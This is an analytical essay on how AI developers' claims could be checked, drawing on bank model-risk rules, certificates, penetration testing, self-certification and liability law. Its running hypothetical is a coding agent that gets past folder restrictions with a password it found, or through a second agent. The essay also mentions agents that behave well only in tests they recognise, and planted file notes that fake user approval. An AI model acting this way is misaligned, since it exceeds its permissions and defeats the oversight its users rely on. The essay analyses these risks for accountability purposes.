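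Even honest auditors find little of the fraud that comes to light. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 1,921 cases of fraud by employees and managers for its 2024 report. External auditors uncovered about 3 percent of them, while tips uncovered 43 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to auditors, because many of the thefts were too small to be material and the prospect of an audit may deter people from stealing. Still, it suggests that audits should not be the only way to uncover wrongdoing. Brundage and colleagues treat legal protection for whistleblowers as a complement to AI audits for a similar reason, since companies are less likely to make misleading statements when their staff feel safe reporting them.

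Auditing standards require auditors to seek only reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material fraud, but many people believe a clean audit guarantees that the company is honest. Auditors call this difference the "expectation gap". The gap could well be wider for AI, because accountants share a standard meaning of "audit" and AI auditors do not. The public comments that the NTIA drew on included the idea that AI auditors should disclose their terms of engagement and methods, because AI audits take many forms and answer different questions.

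### Bank rules on model risk

US bank supervisors have dealt with a problem closer to AI, namely how a company should check a mathematical model whose mistakes can be expensive. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how strongly losses would move together under stress. An American Banker opinion column, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, says that the models "confidently produced wrong results" and that too few people inside the banks were in a position to challenge them. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017.

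The main idea in SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", which means that objective and informed people analyse a model critically, find its limitations and get the bank to make changes. According to the Federal Reserve, this depends on incentives, competence and influence. For example, an analyst who reviews a bank's lending model has the wrong incentive if their bonus rises with the number of loans. An analyst who cannot follow the statistics will miss the faults, and if the head of lending can overrule the analyst, the faults they find will not be corrected.

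Effective challenge transfers well to AI developers because its conditions concern people rather than mathematics. A developer's own testers may know the model best, but Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a release date. Outside testers are freer to criticise but usually have little influence over the release. To find out whether a developer allows effective challenge, one could ask when a reviewer last delayed a release and what happened to that reviewer afterwards.

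In the OCC's (2011) summary, a bank validates a model by evaluating its conceptual soundness, monitoring it in use and comparing its outputs with outcomes. Suppose a bank has a conventional model that estimates the chance that a small business will default within a year, and has also bought a language model that reads a business's accounts and drafts a memo for the loan officer.

Conceptual soundness means that the model's design makes sense. For the default model, a reviewer asks why late payments should predict default, and whether the data include a recession. For the language model, nobody can list the factors behind a sentence in the memo and give a reason for each. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies' current text, treats interpretability measures, which try to show what drives an output, or comparison with other models as more practical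 than examining theory for some models. It also recommends starting from a clear statement of purpose. A general-purpose model doesn't come with one, so the bank would have to write its own, such as "drafts memos on loans below $500,000, for review by an officer". A reviewer could then judge whether the model suits that task, which is easier than judging its soundness in general.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. Suppose the default model gave each of 1,000 businesses a 4 percent chance of defaulting. The bank expected 40 defaults, but 70 occurred. If defaults are independent, chance typically moves the total by about six in either direction. The 30 extra defaults therefore mean that the model is wrong, or that defaults are not independent, a possibility that banks took too lightly before 2008.

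A memo has no such outcome, because the business may repay its loan even if the memo contained an invented revenue figure. The bank can ask officers to compare a sample of memos with the borrowers' files and count the errors. This is worth doing, but it measures agreement with the officers, who may miss plausible mistakes.

The coding agent is a better subject for outcomes analysis. If the bank uses it, the bank's logs can show each refused command and what the agent did next. Because these records come from real use, this borrowed method partly avoids the problem of agents that behave well only in tests they recognise, much as road measurements did for Volkswagen's cars. However, the evidence arrives only after the agent is already at work, and a log may not record a restriction that the agent found a way around.

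Ongoing monitoring fits language models best of the three. A bank checks whether a model still performs as expected when the bank's customers, products or markets change. The vendor of a language model can also change the model itself. The bank could keep 200 old loan files, rerun them after every update and look for changes in the memos. This would show whether the memos had changed, but not whether the new ones were better.

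A bank can more easily name the person responsible for one loan-default model than for a decision that passed through five AI agents. The opinion column in American Banker also warns that errors spread between agents because one agent's output becomes the next one's input, whereas SR 11-7 governed individual models with named owners. This overstates the difference, since the 2011 guidance already covered aggregate model risk as well as the risk of each model.

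A larger limitation is that these rules apply to banks and not to the developers of the models they use. If the language model invents a revenue figure, supervisors can question the bank that relied on it, but they treat the developer only as a vendor. The Federal Reserve expects a bank to understand and monitor the models it buys, but acknowledges that the vendor may not share the code, data or methodology. A very large bank might make access a condition of its contract, but a small one has little bargaining power and may have to rely on the developer's system card.

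### The 2026 revision and the missing request for information

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. It keeps effective challenge and the three components of validation but is milder. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following it. They can still act if a bank manages its models poorly and this leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

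In a footnote, the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The only reason the agencies give is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers conventional statistical models and other kinds of AI.

This footnote shows only that the supervisors with the most developed rules for checking models were not ready to apply those rules to language models. The reason they gave concerns the pace of change, and they did not report any trial in which validation of a language model had failed. They also did not exempt banks from managing the risk, because the same footnote leaves it to each bank's risk management to determine suitable controls for tools outside the guidance.

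SR 26-2's definition of a model may be a better sign of a poor fit. It covers methods that turn input data into "quantitative estimates". A default probability is a quantitative estimate, but a memo or a command to delete a file is not. Even without the footnote, a bank could have argued that many uses of language models fell outside the definition.

Commentators in the banking press disagreed about the exclusion. The column on unanswered questions approved of dropping a framework that did not fit, but saw a danger in not replacing it. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* attributed the exclusion to technology changing too fast for any fixed framework, and stressed that existing duties still applied. Supervisors' later conduct fits the second reading better. By June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of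 AI* (2026), they were asking banks about AI during routine examinations. In September, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of US banks, had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. Later that month, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argued that examiners already had usable tools.

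The OCC then issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners, on November 4. The agency now uses "super intelligence" for what the law calls artificial intelligence. The framework is meant mainly for generative and agentic AI, which the April guidance left out. Examiners may use it to supplement existing practices on model risk, technology and compliance, and the OCC (2026) tells them not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

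It also suggests judging a use of AI by its possible consequences and by how much the system can do without a person, rather than by how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start payments may deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that standard, the coding agent would deserve more scrutiny than the model that writes loan memos, even if both ran on the same model.

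*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports the OCC's view that some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems. Banks may need to adapt them because the same input can produce different outputs and because vendors keep updating their models. The summary also mentions monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. A bank needs both because a coding agent that respects 997 restrictions out of 1,000 has an excellent average but could still cause material harm by violating the other three.

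The OCC has therefore chosen to extend its existing rules to AI rather than write separate ones. But the extension is a weak accountability tool. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks and contains no enforceable standards. It gives examiners better questions to ask, but any consequences would have to come from other rules.

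In April the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies also planned to issue a public request for information "in the near future" on model risk, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In July *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a notice from the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to December 2, does not include it, so the agencies had apparently not issued it more than seven months after the announcement. The list does include a September 11 request for comment on proposed guidance about third-party risk, and a November extension of the deadline. That proposal covers banks' dealings with outside suppliers, which for most banks include the developers of their language models.

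## Certificates and security testing taken from software and product safety

A bank that buys a language model can rarely inspect the company that trained it, so it tends to ask for certificates, and companies that sell AI products collect them for this reason. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI agents for accounting firms, announced in May that it had earned AIUC-1, a new certificate for AI agents, in addition to an ISO 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report. A busy buyer could take all three to mean that someone had checked the product and found it safe.

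A certificate or security test report can attest that an organisation follows a process, that one version of a product passed certain tests, or that hired attackers tried to break in and failed.

### Certificates for a process

SOC 2 is a report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls, such as limits on who can reach customers' data and rules for approving changes to software. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants governs the format. The company describes its controls, and the accountants compare them with set criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for other areas such as privacy. For a Type 1 report, they judge whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The result is an opinion, so "SOC 2 report" is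 a more accurate term than "SOC 2 certificate".

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company that adopts it lists its security risks, decides what to do about each one, puts people in charge and regularly checks its own work. An outside certification body reads the company's documents and then visits to see whether staff follow them. If it finds no serious gaps, it issues a certificate, normally for three years, and returns each year for a shorter visit. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same method to the way a company manages AI. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that ISO/IEC 42001 covers this management system and not the behaviour of an agent.

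Suppose the developer of the coding agent has all three documents. It can then say that accountants found its controls effective from January to June, and that its management of security and AI meets the two ISO standards. None of this supports its claim about access restrictions. The SOC 2 report mostly covers how the developer protects data on its own systems, while the agent works on the customer's systems. The ISO 42001 audit is slightly more relevant. If the developer requires an engineer to test the agent against restrictions before each release, the auditor can check that this was done for the last ten releases. But the test might be easy, and the standard sets no limit on how often an agent may guess a password.

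A process certificate is informative when the process largely determines the product. A dairy that heats milk to 72°C for fifteen seconds kills the dangerous bacteria almost every time, so an inspector who reads the temperature records learns a lot about the milk. Nobody knows how to train an AI agent to respect locked folders that reliably, so an inspector who reads the training records learns less about how the agent will behave.

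ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), sets extra requirements for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, because auditing AI management takes specialised knowledge. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. According to *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), a body accredited only to that general standard is not competent to assess technical systems. The new standard should lead to better examinations of how companies manage AI, but certifiers that meet it still have no duty to test an AI agent over many runs.

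### Certificates for a version of a product

A toaster maker that wants the UL mark sends samples to UL, an American safety-testing company. UL's engineers test them against a published standard, and if the samples pass, the maker may put the mark on toasters of the same design. Inspectors later visit the factory to check that the design has not changed. The training company AI CERTs describes a UL certification that also includes controls for AI. Applicants give UL architecture diagrams, source code and data from use. UL then issues a three-year certificate, visits yearly, and can suspend the certificate if the product changes.

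A manufacturer uses the CE mark to declare that a product meets European Union law. Many products don't have to be tested by anyone outside the company. For riskier ones, an outside organisation called a notified body examines the design, the product or the company's quality system. The law for each type of product sets out which of these it examines, usually by drawing on eight standard procedures. Jacobs and colleagues add that the mark does not protect a company from product liability.

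A product certificate would directly concern the coding agent's behaviour. Suppose a laboratory stages 1,000 access restrictions and version 4.1 of the agent stops at every one. The developer may say that version 4.1 passed the laboratory's tests, but not that the agent always stops, because 1,000 passes are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a bypass rate of up to about 0.3 percent. If customers' agents meet 50,000 restrictions a day, there could be up to about 150 bypasses a day, or more if the agent recognised that it was being tested.

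When the coding agent's developer releases version 4.2, the certificate is still accurate about version 4.1, but customers no longer use that version. A toaster maker that changes the colour of the casing can be fairly sure that the heating element will behave as before, but the developer can't be sure of this for an agent that has had new instructions or extra training. The certificate has therefore in effect lapsed, even if it has two years left to run.

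### Hired attackers

In a penetration test, a company pays security specialists to attack its systems. The contract sets out which systems they may attack, by what methods and for how long, and whether they start with inside information, such as source code. The testers look for weaknesses, try to exploit them, and see how far into the systems they can get. They then report each weakness and how serious it is. The company fixes the weaknesses, and the testers often come back to check the fixes.

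After a security test, the company may say which firm attacked which systems, and when, and that it has fixed the serious faults. If the testers found nothing, that result partly reflects how much time and access they had. A team with two weeks and no source code may miss a hole that a patient criminal would find in three months.

Penetration testers are well suited to disproving the claim about the coding agent, because they look for the worst case rather than the average one. They might leave a note in a file stating that the user has approved access to the payroll folder. If the agent reads the note and opens the folder without asking, the claim is false.

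However, the agent might also open the folder when nobody is attacking it, because the password is in a nearby file and using it is the quickest way to finish the job. A conventional penetration test would probably miss this, because the testers look for ways to break in themselves and here the agent does it during its own work. To find the problem, they would have to give the agent ordinary tasks and watch what it does, which is closer to a behavioural test. Penetration testing is also a precedent for giving outsiders access to sensitive information. Companies routinely do this under controlled terms, and Brundage and colleagues cite the practice as a reason to think that AI developers could do the same for auditors.

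### What a good process can catch

Defenders of process certificates can fairly reply that a laboratory can test only for faults that somebody thought of. Perhaps nobody thought to test whether the coding agent, when refused access to a folder, would ask a second agent with wider permissions to open it. A developer whose staff read a sample of refused commands every week might notice this behaviour within days. An auditor can check that staff do the reading and that someone acts on what they find.

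Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's accreditation body but write in their own name, go further. They argue that when a system keeps learning, or when nobody can predict its behaviour from its design, examining the product without also examining the organisation behind it is "inconclusive". What matters then is how the organisation deals with changes and surprises. They offer no data for this, but their reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since many of the surprises will come after the laboratory has finished testing.

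But reading the logs weekly catches only the bypasses that leave a trace, and only after they have happened to a customer. A buyer can also learn from a certificate that staff read the logs, but little about whether they noticed anything. The buyer could ask for a list of the faults that the developer's procedures caught last year and how long each took to fix. A developer that listed twenty would inspire more confidence than one that listed none. Jacobs and colleagues think assessors should examine both the system and the organisation, and keep doing so while people use the system.

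### Standards that are too easy to meet

A certificate is only as demanding as the standard behind it. The best recent evidence comes from crime laboratories, which use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret samples containing DNA from several people. The software compares how well the evidence fits two hypotheses, typically that the suspect contributed to the sample and that they did not. US laboratories have to test the software before using it in real cases, and ASB 018, a standard published in 2020, sets out what the tests should cover.

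In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) checked five public test reports on one program, STRmix, against this standard. The reports run to more than 280 pages. The researchers listed every action the standard requires of a laboratory and looked for any passage that could count as fulfilling it. On this reading, all five reports complied.

The standard was supposed to lead laboratories to set limits on the software's use, but in these reports none of the five laboratories used the failures it had observed to rule out any type of DNA sample. The Maryland State Police found false negative rates of up to 16 percent and false positive rates of up to 1.3 percent, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected", though they had not stated in advance what rates they would accept.

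Some laboratories also left the analyst's judgment out of their tests. Before running the software, an analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to the sample, and a wrong estimate can distort the result. In one New York City report, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples. Laboratories in Maryland and Palm Beach gave the software the true number, which an analyst in a real case would not know.

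Jin and colleagues put much of the blame on the wording of ASB 018, which requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate. A laboratory can do both with hardly any testing. An AI standard that required developers to "address" access restrictions would have the same flaw. If the standard instead required the agent to stop at 999 of 1,000 restrictions chosen by the auditor, a developer could fail it.

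The study has clear limits. Three of the five reports predate the standard, and only Maryland's is presented as complying with it. The researchers deliberately chose the most permissive reading of the standard, so they show what it allows, not what a strict assessor would accept. The makers of STRmix count 91 US laboratories as users, which suggests roughly a hundred such reports exist, and the five public ones may not be typical. Still, in *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court treated the software's compliance with standards, including ASB 018, as a reason to admit its results.

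New York City's Local Law 144 has a different loophole. Employers that screen candidates with automated tools must commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Jin and colleagues cite research finding that the law's wording gives companies a lot of discretion over whether their software is covered. An employer that has published no audit may be breaking the law or may have decided that its tool doesn't count, and a job applicant cannot tell which. This also makes compliance hard to measure, because a count of published audits does not show how many employers should have published one. Other studies cited by Jin and colleagues found that an audit could satisfy the law and still assess bias incompletely.

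### Companies that certify their own products

The Boeing 737 MAX is the usual warning about letting companies check themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had relied for decades on Boeing's engineers to help certify aircraft, and in 2005, after industry lobbying, it adopted rules that gave manufacturers more control. By 2018, the agency was letting Boeing certify 96 percent of its own work, according to Bend Bulletin's *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing’s 737 Max crisis*. That figure comes from an unnamed agency official and covers Boeing's work in general, though people sometimes take it as the share of the 737 MAX's parts that Boeing certified.

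The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* recounts two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people in October 2018 and 157 in March 2019. In both, an automatic system pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made that system more powerful during development, and some of the FAA engineers responsible for certification did not know. A customer who relies on a certificate for version 4.1 of the coding agent while running version 4.2 is in much the same position.

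The 96 percent figure is weaker evidence against self-certification than it appears, because it doesn't distinguish seat fittings from flight controls. Delegation was also routine during the twenty years before 2018, when US commercial aviation deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95 percent. In a statement that Willis quotes, the FAA insisted that it had "never allowed companies to police themselves or self-certify their aircraft". The crashes are better evidence for the narrower claim that regulators who delegate checking need to be told about important changes.

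In 2019 the FAA took back part of Boeing's authority and began issuing the certificate that each new 737 MAX needs before delivery. According to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*, the FAA returned this task to Boeing in July 2026, after months in which the two alternated weeks. When the FAA announced that earlier, partial return, it argued that delegation would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design, so they would not have revealed a fault in the design.

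The EU AI Act relies on self-assessment much more openly. It requires a conformity assessment before a company can sell a high-risk AI system. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, companies in seven of these areas assess themselves. Companies in the eighth, biometrics, may need a notified body, but not if they fully apply official European standards.

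Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the steps of a self-assessment. The company verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system also meets them, and then checks that the way it developed and monitors the system matches the documentation. Jacobs and colleagues object that the company has to do this only once. But when a notified body is involved, it keeps checking the quality system and can run further tests on the AI system.

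A general coding agent is not in any of the eight areas, so its developer would need this assessment only if it sold the agent for a listed use, such as ranking job applicants. Even then, the developer would do the assessment itself, and could declare conformity and apply the CE mark without any outsider having seen what the agent does when it reaches a locked folder.

The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", except for changes to a learning system that the company planned and documented at the start. The rule is sensible, but a company that assesses itself will usually be the first to decide whether an update is substantial. It may not know until it has tested the result, as with version 4.2 of the coding agent.

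None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 by adopting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its stated reason is delays in preparing the standards and setting up national conformity assessment systems. The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the postponement gives the standards committee time to finish.

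The Omnibus also amended Article 43, and the text on the Commission's page predates the change. Jacobs and colleagues had criticised the Commission's original proposal for AI inside regulated products. The rules at the time sometimes let an assessor test such a system without examining the company's quality management. The proposal required that examination in every case but sometimes let the assessor skip testing the system.

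### A certificate for agents

In 2025 a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a standard meant to combine the process certificate, the product test and the hired attack. It has more than fifty controls in six areas, including security, reliability and accountability, and it applies to a particular agent rather than a whole company. Two of the company's staff co-wrote the audit proposal by Brundage and colleagues.

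Sigman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which takes four to eight weeks. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm accredited to do the audits, so this is a seller's account. The company seeking certification chooses which agent to certify. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and helps to close them. It then attacks the agent with realistic threats, such as hidden instructions and attempts to extract data. Finally, an accredited auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. Sensiba, another audit firm, mentions thousands of adversarial prompts and a review of the production code, configuration and logs. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the certificate lasts twelve months, provided the company has the agent tested at least every three months.

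This comes closer to the coding agent's claim than SOC 2 or the ISO standards. Sigman lists "unauthorized tool calls" among the things tested, and a command that opens a locked folder could well be one. A certified developer can say that this agent, in the configuration examined, met the standard and passed the latest round of tests. The developer would still need to publish how many restrictions were tested and how many were bypassed before anyone could judge a claim containing the word "whenever". Quarterly tests are better than a yearly visit, but an agent that changes every two weeks would go through about six versions between tests.

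Zeltser's criticisms mostly concern who controls the examination. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the audited company decides what counts as one and which tools and data the audit covers. The company also picks its auditor, and auditors who compete for repeat business have a reason to be quick and lenient. Documents alone can satisfy some controls on safety and harm to society. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

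AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. That is a better incentive than most certifiers have, but it applies only to harms the insurance covers. It also doesn't remove the conflict of interest when AIUC coaches a company through the standard before testing it, which is uncomfortably close to Arthur Andersen's role as both consultant and auditor at Enron.

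Zeltser still advises buyers to treat an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence, as long as they check which agent, tools and model versions it covers and ask for the latest quarterly results. A bank choosing between two coding agents would learn more from those results than from the certificate.

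## Liability and insurance

AIUC can sell insurance along with its certificate because a company whose agent causes damage may have to pay for that damage. This duty comes mostly from tort law, the part of civil law that lets one person sue another for causing harm. A tort claim doesn't require anyone to have inspected the agent beforehand. Lawyers gather the evidence after the accident, and each side has good reason to look for errors in the other's account.

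Suppose a company that runs the heating in apartment blocks uses the coding agent. An employee tells the agent to speed up the web page where tenants report faults. The agent needs a setting in a folder it has no permission to open, so it uses a password from a nearby file and overwrites the whole folder. This raises the hot water limit from 50°C to 75°C, and the next morning a tenant suffers serious burns in the shower.

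### What the tenant would have to prove

The tenant could sue the developer under three kinds of rule, which require different proof.

| Rule | What the tenant must prove | What the tenant can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed the tenant a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would, and so caused a foreseeable injury | A defect in the agent |
| Product liability | The agent is a product, it was defective, and the defect caused the injury | Carelessness, in most versions of the rule |
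| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The developer carried on an abnormally dangerous activity, and that danger caused the injury | Carelessness and defect |

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand reduced reasonable care, the standard for negligence, to a formula. A company should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose software that freezes a session after a refused command costs $500,000 a year and would cut the yearly chance of a $50 million accident from 4 percent to 1 percent. It would prevent $1.5 million of expected harm a year, so the developer was careless to leave it out. If it would cut the chance only from 0.4 percent to 0.1 percent, it would prevent $150,000 of expected harm a year, and the developer acted reasonably. The tenant's lawyer therefore needs an expert to test the agent and estimate whether the chance of an accident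 was closer to 4 percent or 0.4 percent.

The injury must also have been foreseeable. The developer need not have been able to foresee a scalding in a shower, only that an agent which bypasses restrictions could hurt someone. A test log showing three bypasses in a thousand runs would greatly help the tenant's case, which gives developers a reason not to run the test. Courts can partly correct for this by asking what a reasonable developer would have found out. Foreseeability is already in dispute in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

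A product liability claim is about the agent rather than the developer's conduct. A toaster with a loose wire has a manufacturing defect because it differs from the others on the line. Every customer's copy of version 4.1 has the same weights, so the tenant would have to allege a defective design or a missing warning. Courts judge a design by the safety an ordinary consumer would expect, or by whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer.

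Nobody wrote down what the agent should do in every folder, so there is no full specification to compare its behavior with. The developer's published claim is a partial substitute, since a customer who read it would expect the agent to stop and ask. The tenant's expert would do better to offer the freezing software as the alternative design than a different training process. Anyone can install the software and count the bypasses, but showing that different training would have been safer may require training another model.

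The tenant can easily show from the logs that the agent changed the temperature limit, and that the hot water caused the burn. It is harder to show that the agent would have stopped if the developer had done its job properly. Suppose an expert reruns the task 10,000 times and version 4.1 bypasses the restriction in 30 runs, but in only 20 when it is given the extra training that the tenant says was missing. The missing training then accounts for ten of the 30 bypasses, so the chance that it caused this one is about a third. That is usually too low for a civil claim in the United States, where the claimant generally has to show that causation is more likely than not. If the training would have cut the number to six, the chance is 80 percent and the tenant should win. American courts have used similar arithmetic in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals, where some ask whether exposure at least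 doubled the risk.

The developer will also blame the heating company, which left a password in a readable file and fitted no mechanical limit on the water temperature, and the company's employee, who didn't check the agent's changes. An employer is usually liable for its employees' mistakes, so a jury might assign 60 percent of the fault to the developer and 40 percent to the heating company. Some US states would make each pay only its share, while others would let the tenant collect the full damages from either one.

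Contracts can then shift the cost again. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent. Such a term wouldn't bind the tenant, who never signed it, but a similar one could require the heating company to reimburse the developer for what it pays the tenant. The developer would then have less reason to fix the agent.

Most of these arguments would not matter under strict liability for dangerous activities. But courts have traditionally reserved that rule for things like explosives and wild animals, and the tenant would have to persuade them that it should also cover a coding agent.

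### The European directives

A tenant in the European Union will soon have an easier case. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Claimants must prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not carelessness. According to Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024), the directive covers stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems, which settles a long argument about whether software counted as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* states that the directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, so a claim over an agent released this autumn may still fall under the old rules.

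The directive makes its largest concessions on proof. Once the tenant has made the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, such as test results. Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, describes three situations in which the court presumes a defect unless the developer shows otherwise:

- The developer refuses to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
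- The product obviously malfunctions in normal use.

The presumption about safety rules will do little to help the tenant, because the AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems mostly do not cover general coding agents. The presumption about disclosure is more useful, because a developer can no longer gain by withholding its test logs. A court may also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

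A developer can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. An agent that behaves well in every test it recognises could have such a defect. The defence is therefore easier to establish when the available tests are poorer.

The directive also lets only people claim, and only for certain losses. The tenant can claim for burns and medically recognised psychological harm, but the heating company can't claim for lost rent or the cost of repairing its system. A firm that resells the agent under its own brand is liable as if it had made the agent, but ActuIA notes that this liability doesn't cover money the agent loses.

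The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people suing over someone's fault by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume a link between the fault and what the AI did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament, Socialist and Green members called for liability legislation. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. But fines under the AI Act go to public authorities, so they wouldn't pay the tenant's hospital bill.

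The gap is clearest for harm before release. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes growing debate over who is responsible when agents do damage during testing. The product directive doesn't cover a model that its developer has not yet put on the market or into service, and Hugging Face couldn't have claimed under it anyway, because it is a company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc.

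### American lawsuits and bills

American courts are already hearing these arguments, mostly in cases about what chatbots told people rather than what agents did. The main rulings so far have decided whether cases may continue and have not settled whether a chatbot was defective.

The most cited ruling came in May 2025, in a suit over the death of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI's chatbots. The defendant companies argued that a chatbot's output was protected speech, but the judge found they had not explained why a language model's words are speech (Brittain, 2025). The judge also let a claim of defective design proceed under strict product liability (Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety*, 2026). Product liability has covered tangible products and not services (SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*), so if a chatbot is a service, claimants mostly have to rely on negligence claims.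 The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

The California Superior Court's February 3 order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), brought suits against OpenAI from several counties before one court. The National Law Review counts twelve suits, with claims that the company rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing. One concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), his family argues that ChatGPT was defective because it did not meet an ordinary consumer's expectations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI disputes causation, arguing that the chatbot told Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years before using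 it.

The tenant would have less trouble here because the coding agent changed the temperature limit itself, whereas in the chatbot cases the output led to harm only through a person's own decision.

Other cases have survived early challenges. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). In July a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue Google for defamation over statements by its Bard chatbot (Claims Journal, 2026). OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

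Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, alleging mainly that it made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The suits also cite the Hugging Face breach, and Iowa adds a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. Texas sued OpenAI under consumer protection law the same month, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

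A state that sues over a misleading claim can usually avoid the hardest questions about defect and causation, because it doesn't have to trace one person's injury to one flaw. In a suit against the coding agent's developer, it could start by comparing the developer's "whenever" claim with a log of bypasses. But a developer that promises nothing specific about its agent is harder to sue on this basis.

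One bill in Congress would expand AI developers' liability, and another would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue over defective design or missing warnings. A company that substantially modified a system could be liable as its developer. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would shield developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish technical documentation. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have gone further than either by making developers strictly liable for some harms to people who, like the tenant, never used the model.

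### Punitive damages for uninsurable harm

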